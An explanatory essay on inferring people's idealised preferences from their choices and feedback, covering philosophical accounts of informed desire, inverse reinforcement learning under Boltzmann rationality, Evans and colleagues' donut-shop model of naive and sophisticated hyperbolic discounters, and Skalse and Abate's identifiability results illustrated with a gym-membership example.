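# Learning idealised preferences from human choices and feedback

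## What an idealised preference is and why choices do not reveal it

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer with full information, enough time to think and no lapse of self-control. It differs from a revealed preference, which is the ranking of options that an observer infers from the person's choices, and from a stated preference, which is what the person says they want. All three can differ. For example, a woman might light a cigarette a week after telling her doctor that she wants to stop smoking. Neither her choice nor her statement is enough to establish what she would want if she had considered the medical evidence with a clear head.

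The difference matters in practice because many computer systems now learn what people want by watching them. A video service counts clicks and minutes watched, and developers train chatbots on which of two answers people pick. These systems have access only to people's choices and statements. Researchers in machine learning, economics and moral philosophy all ask whether idealised preferences can be inferred from this evidence by modelling how people err.

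*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been exactly right, so the host can't tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

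### Information, time and self-control

Philosophers arrived at the idea of an idealised preference while trying to define what is good for a person in terms of what that person desires. The difficulty is that people can desire things that are bad for them. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe cherry allergy. The usual solution is to count only what the person would want if they knew the facts.

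Knowledge alone may not be enough, though. A man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explains that such a man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do too little to change his desire. Sidgwick therefore considered a stricter definition, on which a person's good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them. The absence of later regret would be an inadequate test, because some conduct changes people until they want their lesser good more than their greater. Sidgwick thought the stricter definition intelligible but ultimately preferred one that gives reason its own authority over desire. As Heathwood recounts, John Rawls adopted a version of the stricter definition in 1971, identifying a person's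 good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

In 1979 Richard Brandt turned the thought experiment into something closer to a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, vividly and at an appropriate time, without the influence of evaluative language, reward, punishment or personal prestige. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived this treatment. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger may keep the craving through any amount of information, and so may an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends. Brandt's definition then classes those cravings as rational. Brandt had noticed that some deeply learned desires would pass his test, and he accepted the result.

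That result is a good reason to treat better information, more time to think and more self-control as separate corrections. Better information removes the desire for the pie. More time to think helps someone who has the facts but has not yet put them together, such as a tenant who knows the rent and the train fare but signs the lease before adding them up. The alcoholic lacks self-control, which neither information nor time to think supplies. A learning system that corrects for ignorance may therefore not correct for haste or temptation.

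Peter Railton added a refinement in 1986. He held that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want (Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). He added this step because the informed self may have acquired tastes and talents that the actual person lacks. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's desire to solve hard problems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well, so Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. Critics doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the sense the theory needs.

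### Possible targets for a machine

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, inherited these distinctions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that a system could aim at on a person's behalf:

- instructions: it does what the person tells it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what the person means by the instruction;
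- revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour indicates they prefer;
- informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and informed;
- interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Idealised preferences are a kind of informed preference, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely only on revealed preferences, which are the ones people show through their choices. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future severely. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And people who have been deprived may come to want less. Using informed preferences helps mainly with choices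 that harm the chooser, and only with some of those. A rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or someone else, so an idealised preference is not necessarily a good one. Idealised preferences are also harder to observe. Gabriel says the designer has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people actually show, and the method is then no longer strictly empirical.

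Few researchers now defend revealed preference as a sufficient target, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus against it. Yet when Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values and 79% never defined values. They built their sample from four initial papers, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, so the figures probably overstate how common this is across the field. Still, these are the methods developers use to train chatbots.

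Researchers' choice of method tends to determine which kind of preference they are trying to learn, often without their saying so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies the standard technique for learning goals from behaviour under revealed preferences, and attempts to remove cognitive biases under informed preferences. The two kinds of method work in mostly the same way.

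### From behaviour to reward

That standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to how much each state or action is worth. The machine then searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. IRL instead starts from a person's policy and infers the reward function behind it.

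Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward functions produce behaviour, biases included. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm looks for reward functions that the model maps to the observed behaviour.

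The simplest behavioural model has people always taking the best action. Since they plainly do not, many algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality instead, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

Here Q(a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the person can expect if they take action a and make the best possible choices from then on. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect ones.

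The formula is appealing partly because it allows for mistakes and makes serious ones rare. But for any positive β, an option's probability rises with its Q, so whatever a Boltzmann-rational person does most often is the best thing for them to do. The model therefore cannot represent someone who usually does what they would rather not do, however much noise the researcher allows. It also treats errors as random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that real errors are systematic: people react to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge high and low probabilities.

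Even when the behavioural model is correct, the reward function is often not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data, together with the model's assumptions, would still leave several candidates. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to the value of every option in a one-off choice, for example, changes neither the Boltzmann probabilities nor the best option. The ambiguity becomes serious when reward functions that fit equally well have different best actions. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but they find no such guarantee for a new environment. This is a problem for learning idealised preferences, because helping people choose better usually means changing the circumstances in which they choose.

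Learning from human feedback relies on the same noisy-choice assumption. To train a chatbot, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to score well on it, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the comparisons are linked to rewards by the Boltzmann rule with two options, under which people pick the better answer more reliably when the gap in reward is larger. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does not need a separate reward model, but Smart and colleagues point out that it still learns from preference data. If raters are in a hurry and tend to favour whichever answer sounds more confident, a model that allows only for random error will treat that bias as a real difference in how good the answers are.

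### A smoker who lights up nine times in ten

Suppose a smoker lights up on nine occasions out of ten. Let u be how much more smoking is worth to her than abstaining, and set β = 1, which amounts to one unit of noise. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds that she smokes are exp(u) to 1. The observed odds are 9 to 1, so u = ln 9, or about 2.2. The algorithm infers that she values smoking more than abstaining, and a machine acting on that inference would keep supplying her with cigarettes.

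Now add to the model a momentary temptation of 3, which pushes her towards the cigarette when it is at hand but forms no part of what she values. The odds become exp(u + 3) to 1. They are still 9 to 1 in the data, so u = ln 9 − 3, or about −0.8. On this reading she would be better off abstaining, and the machine should help her to do so. Other assumed temptations give other answers:

| Assumed temptation | Inferred worth of smoking over abstaining | Predicted rate of smoking if the temptation vanished |
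|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2.2 (ln 9) | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 5 | −2.8 | 6% |

Every row reproduces her record exactly. Watching her for ten more years would measure the 90% rate more precisely but would not favour any row over another, so the worth of smoking is not identifiable from these data. The assumed bias determines whether the inferred worth is positive or negative, and the assumed noise matters too. With β = 0.5 and a temptation of 3, the inferred worth rises back to about 1.4. Leaving temptation out of the model does not avoid the problem, since that is the same as assuming a temptation of zero. If that assumption is false, the model is misspecified, meaning it does not match how the person really behaves, but it will still fit the data perfectly.

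The last column of the table suggests where better evidence might come from. If the smoker decides each morning whether to buy a pack, and has no craving then, we could use her morning decisions to tell the rows apart. But we would also have to assume that the craving is truly absent in the morning and that what she wants then is what she really wants.

### Two selves

Economists have built several models of this kind of conflict. Thomas Schelling (1980), quoted in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, wrote that a person can act like two people, one who hopes for healthy lungs and a long life and another who loves tobacco. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, called their two selves the planner and the doer. The working-paper version, Shefrin and Thaler (1978), has a separate doer for each period of life, who cares only about satisfaction in that period, and a single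 planner with preferences over the whole sequence. (Formal work on IRL uses "planner" differently, for the part of a person that turns a reward function into a policy.) Levine and Fudenberg (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, pair a patient long-run self with a series of short-sighted ones. Their model also accounts for experiments in which people find temptation harder to resist while doing another mental task.

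Treating the reflective self as the real one is the modeller's choice. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but prefers meat at dinner time. He shops at three and knows that he will change his mind. Buying fish is the rational course only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one, and nothing in the pattern of his preferences makes it so. In their other example, a restaurant customer always orders too much because of hunger and the smells from the kitchen, but would order the correct amount by telephone in the afternoon, and recognises this as a bias. The judgement that one preference is a mistake and the other is not comes from the customer or the economist. It is an example of a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as an error or a value, which observation alone cannot supply.

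Kleinberg and colleagues openly take the preferences of the forward-looking self, which they call system 2, as the person's actual ones, over those of the impulsive self, system 1. Most readers will probably agree about the potato chips. A smoker might not agree about cigarettes if they count the evening cigarette among the best moments of the day and regard the morning's resolutions as nagging.

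## The diner who passes a donut shop: inferring preferences and biases together

In the smoker example, the observer had to assume how strong the temptation was. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer the strength of temptation, the person's values and their beliefs together from behaviour. They used a person's whole route to a meal, because a route can show where someone was heading as well as where they ended up.

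The setting is a grid representing a few streets, with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of the same donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and the shortest route to the cafe passes D2. One diner, Alice, starts along this route, then turns off and eats at D2. Her route is a mistake if she wanted a donut, because D1 was closer, and also if she wanted to eat at the cafe, because she should have kept walking. Another diner, Beth, eats at the cafe after taking a longer route that avoids D2.

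### Why Alice turns off and Beth goes the long way

Evans and colleagues explain both routes by hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1+kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. If k = 1 and delays are in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person would rather wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay, never produces this reversal. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* refers to a large literature in which people discount money hyperbolically, though some researchers question whether choices about money measure time preferences at all.

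Alice is a naive agent, meaning that she does not foresee her own reversals. Beth is a sophisticated agent, who foresees them and plans around them. Some invented numbers show how this produces their routes. In the model, each restaurant has one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so an option can be tempting and still be a poor choice overall. Suppose a donut is worth 12 on arrival and −6 a step later, and the cafe is worth 7 on arrival and 7 a step later. Without discounting, the cafe wins by 14 to 6. Let D1 be 6 steps from the start, D2 7 steps, and the cafe 9 steps by the direct route or 11 by the long one. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

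| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.96 | |
| D2 | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| Cafe, direct route | 1.34 | 3.15 |
| Cafe, long route | 1.12 | |

Alice sets out for the cafe by the direct route because 1.34 is the highest value in the first column. Six steps later she is next to D2, where the donut is worth more to her than the cafe, and she turns off. Beth has the same preferences and discount rate, but she knows that the direct route will end at D2, which is worth only 0.83 to her now. The long route is worth 1.12, so she takes it. If roadworks closed the long route, she would go straight to D1. She would walk past D2 only if she valued the cafe enough to resist the donut when she got there, which in this example takes payoffs of about 8.9 instead of 7. People who know their own weaknesses do much the same when they set themselves strict deadlines or put savings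 out of easy reach.

### The planning equations

Evans and colleagues write the choice rule as a version of Boltzmann rationality, with expected utility (EU) in place of Q:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is an action and U(s, a) is the utility it brings at that moment. The second term is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ the next action. The parameter α has the same role as β in the previous section. The delay d is the number of steps ahead the diner is imagining, so it is 0 when she acts.

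The two kinds of diner differ only in how they predict the next action a′:

- the naive diner draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1);
- the sophisticated diner draws a′ from C(s′, 0).

At the start, Alice imagines standing next to D2 but values the options from where she is now, six steps away. The cafe still looks better, so she predicts that she will keep walking. Beth resets the delay to zero, as it will be when she gets there, and correctly predicts that she would stop. Her foresight gives her no more self-control than Alice has, so a sophisticated agent can also give in if every route passes something tempting.

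To allow for ignorance, Evans and colleagues replace the known situation s with a probability distribution p(s) that represents the diner's beliefs. She updates it by Bayes' rule as she sees more of the street, and averages expected utility over the situations she thinks possible.

In this model the idealised preference is U, the diner's utility without the effects of discounting or false beliefs. Treating U as the ideal is a normative assumption, since the equations would be the same for a diner who endorses her discount rate. The model corrects for missing information through p(s) and for weak self-control through k. It doesn't correct for too little time to think, because it assumes that every diner works through all the consequences of every route, with random noise as the only other source of error.

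### From routes back to preferences

To infer a preference, the observer runs the model backwards. A candidate diner is a set of five things, θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α): her beliefs, her utilities, her type, her discount rate and her noise. The type Y records whether she discounts at all and, if she does, whether she is naive or sophisticated. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions a₀ to a_T:

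P(θ | a₀…a_T) ∝ P(a₀…a_T | θ) · P(θ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that such a diner would take this route. The second is the prior, which Evans and colleagues made uniform over a bounded range for each component. They wrote the diner's decision process as a short computer program and used software to evaluate a grid of candidate values. The result is a joint distribution, so a route can be evidence for the combination of a high discount rate and a high value for the cafe without determining either one.

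If the observer assumes that Alice knows which restaurants are open and that the two donut stores are identical, then either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way. In the invented example, her route fits any cafe payoff between about 5.1 and 8.9, a range that depends on k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies the formal problem of how far unlimited data could narrow the range.

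Evans and colleagues inferred one diner's preferences from choices on three maps. On the second map, the diner takes Beth's long route to the cafe. On the other two, which change the streets by closing a road or adding a third donut store, the diner eats donuts. Although the diner eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe only once, the model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that the diner prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts. It has to treat the long detour as noise, so its predictions of later choices are vague.

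A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even. If the prior treats the two restaurants alike, the three episodes have moved the odds from even to about 1.4 to 1. The result also depends on the prior probability of very noisy behaviour. When the researchers lowered it, the probability that the diner prefers the cafe rose. Nobody measured how noisy this diner's choices are, so we can't tell from the route alone which of these probabilities to use.

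Allowing for a bias can shift an inference without reversing it. In a talk on this work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off for seven days. A model that assumes optimal planning infers that this person places a low value on helping. A model that allows for naive discounting infers a higher value, because discounting could explain some of the delay, but the estimate is still low.

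### Temptation or a closed shop

Beth's route is harder to interpret if the Noodle Shop is closed and the observer does not know whether she knew. She may have gone that way for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. If she strongly believed that it was open, her route is most probable when she values noodles highly, but if she believed that it was closed, the route is equally probable however much she likes them.

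Self-control also remains a possible explanation, but it requires a more specific set of values. If Beth cared little for the cafe, she would have gone straight to a donut store, whatever her discount rate. If she cared about it a lot relative to that rate, she could have walked past D2 without going in. In the invented example, the detour makes sense only if the cafe's payoff is between about 6.0 and 8.9.

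Evans and colleagues showed Beth's route, with the Noodle Shop closed, to 40 people, and Alice's route to another 31. They gave no earlier episodes and no assurance that the diner's beliefs were correct. The participants wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. For Alice, a false belief meant not knowing that D1 was open, and a preference meant liking D2 more than D1. False beliefs and preferences scored higher than temptation in both the participants' answers and the model's results. In the model, this is because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of utilities. Evans and colleagues also report that the three highest-scoring explanations were the same for the participants and the model. This is a weak test, because there were only three named categories and one for everything else.

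The rival explanations matter because they call for different help. Beth needs to know the Noodle Shop's opening hours if she thought it was open, but she needs a route without donuts if she is avoiding them. An observer could learn more by watching her the next day, when she knows that the shop is shut. If she takes the long way again, the false belief no longer explains it, but she may simply enjoy the walk. To test that, the observer would need to watch her on a day when D2 was closed, and assume that she knew it was.

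Alice's behaviour could also come from uncertainty about future rewards, without temptation or a mistake about opening hours. Suppose she can only estimate those rewards, with errors whose variance grows in proportion to the delay, and she sensibly gives less weight to less reliable estimates. She will then act as if she discounted hyperbolically, including preference reversals. Because she has no self-control problem, she has no reason to restrict her own future choices. Beth's detour is therefore evidence against this explanation of her own behaviour, but Alice's route is consistent with it.

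### Human judges as the yardstick

Alice and Beth are fictional, so Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check the model against. They compared its inferences with people's judgements instead, reasoning that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's or Beth's route. They already knew that the diner had accurate information, and two earlier episodes had suggested a preference for the cafe. Each participant gave a score from 1 to 3 to four explanations, which the researchers had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding it scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or, for Beth, liking a long walk. Because participants already had good reason to rule out ignorance as an explanation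 and assume a preference for the cafe, the experiment shows that people find temptation plausible once they know what the diner wants. It provides less evidence about whether they can infer what the diner wants from the route.

The three-map example is a better test of that. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The 95% interval was plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split, so "the majority of subjects" somewhat overstates the result. Still, if people just counted meals, nearly all of them would have inferred a preference for donuts. The result is good evidence that many people do not equate what someone chooses most often with what that person values most.

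The agreement between the model and the judges is much weaker evidence that the model found anyone's idealised preference. Suppose the diner really loved donuts and took the long route once out of curiosity. The model and most of the judges would then be wrong, but they would agree just as closely. Their agreement shows that they share assumptions about temptation. Those assumptions may be right, but the experiments did not test them.

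The judges could also read the restaurants' names, and most people have opinions about donuts and vegetarian food. The model lacked this information and started from uniform priors. An experiment with neutral names, such as Restaurant A and Restaurant B, would show how much of the human judgement came from the route rather than the names. Evans and colleagues acknowledged the general problem and named alternatives to human judgement and more realistic settings as their two priorities for further work.

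The model is also limited to finding the biases that its designers put into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) agrees that a system can correct for a bias if the designer knows what it is, but the designer may pick the wrong one.

### Planners who think only a few steps ahead

Later researchers kept the basic method of modelling how a person decides, errors included, and then inferring the person's preferences from their choices, but some modelled different errors. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) replaces the hyperbolic discounter with a person split into system 1 and system 2. A standard IRL algorithm that treats such a person as rational can infer the wrong goals and recommend changes that make them worse off. An algorithm adapted to the two-system model infers the goals correctly if that model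 is true of the person.

Much of the later work deals with people thinking too little before they choose, an error that Evans and colleagues left out of the donut model. They began to address it in the talk, with the example of a hiker who chooses a spectacular peak despite a small risk of disaster. An observer who assumes the hiker plans perfectly has to conclude that he considers the view worth the risk. But if the hiker imagined only a few possible outcomes, disaster may not have been among them, and he may value his safety as much as anyone.

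Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a fuller model of this kind of person. Their agent searches a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, then plans again. It can also confuse its goal with a similar one, or take an action it did not intend. The observer updates the probabilities of the possible goals after each action, using sequential inverse plan search, which tracks a few hundred candidate explanations at a time.

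In one test, an agent in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors, but it uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs. As soon as it opened that door, human observers and the new model both inferred that it wanted the red gem, even though the gem was now out of reach. A Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Over 16 such sequences, the new model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. In a second task, where the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, the correlation was 0.86 with 27 people.

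The researchers chose each agent's goal, so these experiments had correct answers, and participants were paid more for giving the true goal a higher probability. But Alanqary and colleagues scored their model by its agreement with people, and chose its parameters to maximise that agreement. The Boltzmann model also did well in the word task when the planning mistakes took only one or two actions to undo. Random noise seems to account adequately for small slips, but it fails when a mistake shapes everything that follows, as it does for the agent that locks itself out.

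Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, tested a model of limited thinking against what people did. They modelled each person as having a budget that controls how long a planning algorithm runs, and inferred the budget together with the goal. Their model matched or beat Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant and predicting the next move in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with the chess players' skill. This is stronger evidence than agreement between observers. But we already know that chess players want to win, so predicting their moves well shows that the model captures how they fall short, but doesn't show whether it could infer what they want.

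A single budget per person may still be too simple, since people look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) therefore combines policies that plan to different depths, in proportions that vary with the situation. All the policies share one reward function, which is important for recovering a preference because it stops the algorithm from explaining a short-sighted choice as a momentary change in the person's values.

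### Attention, scale and chatbot training

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, went further in separating the two unknowns by assuming that the reward is known and inferring only the bias. Their simulated drivers notice only some of the objects on the road. One might tend to overlook ice, for example, and plan as if it were not there. From 125 journeys by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but did poorly on parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to notice it whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. The errors with the worst consequences may therefore be among the hardest to estimate.

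Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an IRL algorithm could explain one ice-ignoring driver's behaviour without assuming an attentional bias. The algorithm could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate, but it still could not reproduce the behaviour. This is more encouraging than the smoker example, where every assumed temptation fitted perfectly, because it suggests that rich enough behaviour can count against the assumption that a person has no bias. However, a more flexible reward function might have fitted better. In a final test, they recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes taken from recordings of real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers.

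Larger problems can force researchers to give up some of what the donut example achieved. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), robots learn from demonstrations, but calculating the probability of every small movement under every possible goal would take too much computation. The method instead gives zero probability to any goal that the demonstration did not reach. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the method rules out the coaster as the goal. Applied to the donut example, this rule would lead to the conclusion that Alice never wanted to eat at the cafe. *AutoToM* (2025) addresses a different obstacle, the need to design a model by hand for each situation. It automatically proposes a model of the person's beliefs and goals, then adjusts it.

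Two papers from May 2026 reconsider the Boltzmann assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strong assumption about someone who is supposed to be fallible. The paper instead studies people who are still learning to act well. Knowing that a learner's average losses shrink to zero is generally not enough to recover their full preferences, because someone who settles on the best option may reveal little about how they rank the others.

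*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a simpler correction to chatbot training. It lowers β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias probably distorted the rater's judgement, so that those comparisons count for less. Designers do not need a detailed model of the bias like the one Evans and colleagues used for Alice. But if nearly all the raters share a bias on some question, a lower but still positive β will weaken the wrong conclusion without reversing it.

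## The hyperbolic discounter: what unlimited data leaves undecided

Evans and colleagues had only a few short routes to learn from, but even watching someone indefinitely may not reveal what they would choose if they were patient. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (December 2024). Their result holds even when the observer knows how steeply the person discounts, how noisy their choices are and whether they foresee their own reversals.

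### A gym membership

Their example is a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits a step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The discount weight is 1/(1+t), so a reward one step away counts for a half and a reward two steps away for a third. At the start, the plans are worth:

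- go home: 0;
- buy, then go home: −1;
- buy, exercise and enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

The third plan looks best. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so they would rather go home. Their choice depends on how they deal with this reversal. Besides naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate define a resolute agent, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

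| Agent | What they do | Total reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys, then exercises | 13 |
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 |

Warning the naive person about their future behaviour would make them sophisticated and save them the price of the membership. To gain the 13, they would need self-control or someone to hold them to the plan.

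To allow for noise, Skalse and Abate give each type of agent its own version of the Boltzmann rule. A naive agent's value for an action, Qᴺ(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best plan available afterwards. At the start, Qᴺ is 1 for buying a membership and 0 for going home. Once the agent has bought one, Qᴺ is −1 for exercising and 0 for going home. With β = 1, the naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time.

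### A second person who behaves identically

The paper doesn't give a rival reward function for the gym, but one possibility is that buying is worth +1, exercising −1, and both enjoying the benefits and going home 0. A person with these rewards likes having a membership card, perhaps because they can tell people they've joined a gym, but doesn't value the benefits of exercise.

| | First person | Second person |
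|---|---|---|
| Qᴺ of buying minus going home | 1 | 1 |
| Qᴺ of exercising minus going home | −1 | −1 |
| Buying and exercising, undiscounted | 13 | 0 |
| Buying and going home, undiscounted | −1 | 1 |

If both people are naive, they make every choice with the same probabilities, so no amount of watching them in this gym will tell them apart. Yet without discounting, the first person should exercise, and the second should buy the card and go home. Under exponential discounting, exercising is still best for the first person whenever the discount factor per step is above about 0.59, and it is never best for the second.

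The second reward function takes the behaviour at face value: the person buys because they like buying and skips the exercise because they dislike it. In the standard models, this kind of explanation is always available, even when it is wrong. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, that an observer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability and fit the data perfectly.

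If these two people were sophisticated, we could tell them apart from their choices, because the first would go home at once and the second would buy. But the sophisticated version of the first person makes the same choices as a different person, who values buying and exercising at −1 each and the benefits at 0. Both stay at home, the first because they know they would never go to the gym and the other because they would gain nothing from it.

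### Potential shaping

The general result rests on an idea called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described for exponential discounting in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the rewards as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the exponential discount factor and s′ is the next state. The person gains the discounted potential of a state on entering it and loses the undiscounted potential on leaving. This lowers the Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Behaviour stays the same because Boltzmann choices depend only on differences in Q between actions.

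For other kinds of discounting, Skalse and Abate define the change by its effect. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if there is some Φ for which

Qᴺ₂(s, a) = Qᴺ₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a.

Sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition with the sophisticated agent's values, Qˢ. Write n(R) for the policy of a noisy naive agent with reward function R, and s(R) for that of a sophisticated one. The theorems are then:

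- n(R₁) = n(R₂) if and only if R₁ and R₂ differ by naive potential shaping;
- s(R₁) = s(R₂) if and only if R₁ and R₂ differ by sophisticated potential shaping.

They also prove that a matching R₂ exists for every R₁ and every choice of Φ, so even unlimited data leave one number per state undecided. They assume episodic environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps, because total hyperbolically discounted reward can otherwise be infinite. They do not determine the exact form of the ambiguity for resolute agents.

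In the gym example, Φ is 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 everywhere else. Removing the 30 makes exercise less attractive by 15 to someone about to do it, so the reward for exercising has to rise by 15, from −16 to −1. From the start, however, the added 15 is worth 7.5 and the missing 30 is worth 10. The plan to exercise is therefore worth 2.5 less and now looks worse than buying and going home, so the reward for buying has to rise by 2 to make buying as attractive as before. Under exponential discounting, the gain and the loss would cancel at any distance. With hyperbolic discounting, we have to work backwards from the last state, correcting each reward in turn, and there is no simple formula for the result.

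### A loan that only a patient person would refuse

Another of their theorems shows that the free numbers can nearly always affect what the patient person should do. Let d be the observed person's discount function and γ the exponential factor we want to use for the patient ranking. If d(1)/d(0) ≠ γ, then in any episodic environment where the person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state other than the end, every reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under γ. The theorem covers naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A hyperbolic discounter has d(1)/d(0) = 1/(1+k), which is below 1 for any positive k, so the theorem applies whenever the patient ranking has no discounting (γ = 1).

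The proof amounts to offering the person a loan. They receive an extra reward x on entering some state and lose x/d(1) on leaving it, whatever they do there. In the gym example, the person gets x when they buy the membership and pays back 2x at the next step, whether they exercise or go home. They value reward at the next step half as much as immediate reward, so they are indifferent to the loan when they take it out. Once inside, they owe 2x either way. All three types of agent therefore behave as before, but a patient person would see the loan as charging 100% interest.

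With x = 14, buying is worth 13, exercising −44, going home after buying −28, and enjoying the benefits still 30. Without discounting, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 in total, compared with 13 in the original example, so the patient choice is to stay away from the gym.

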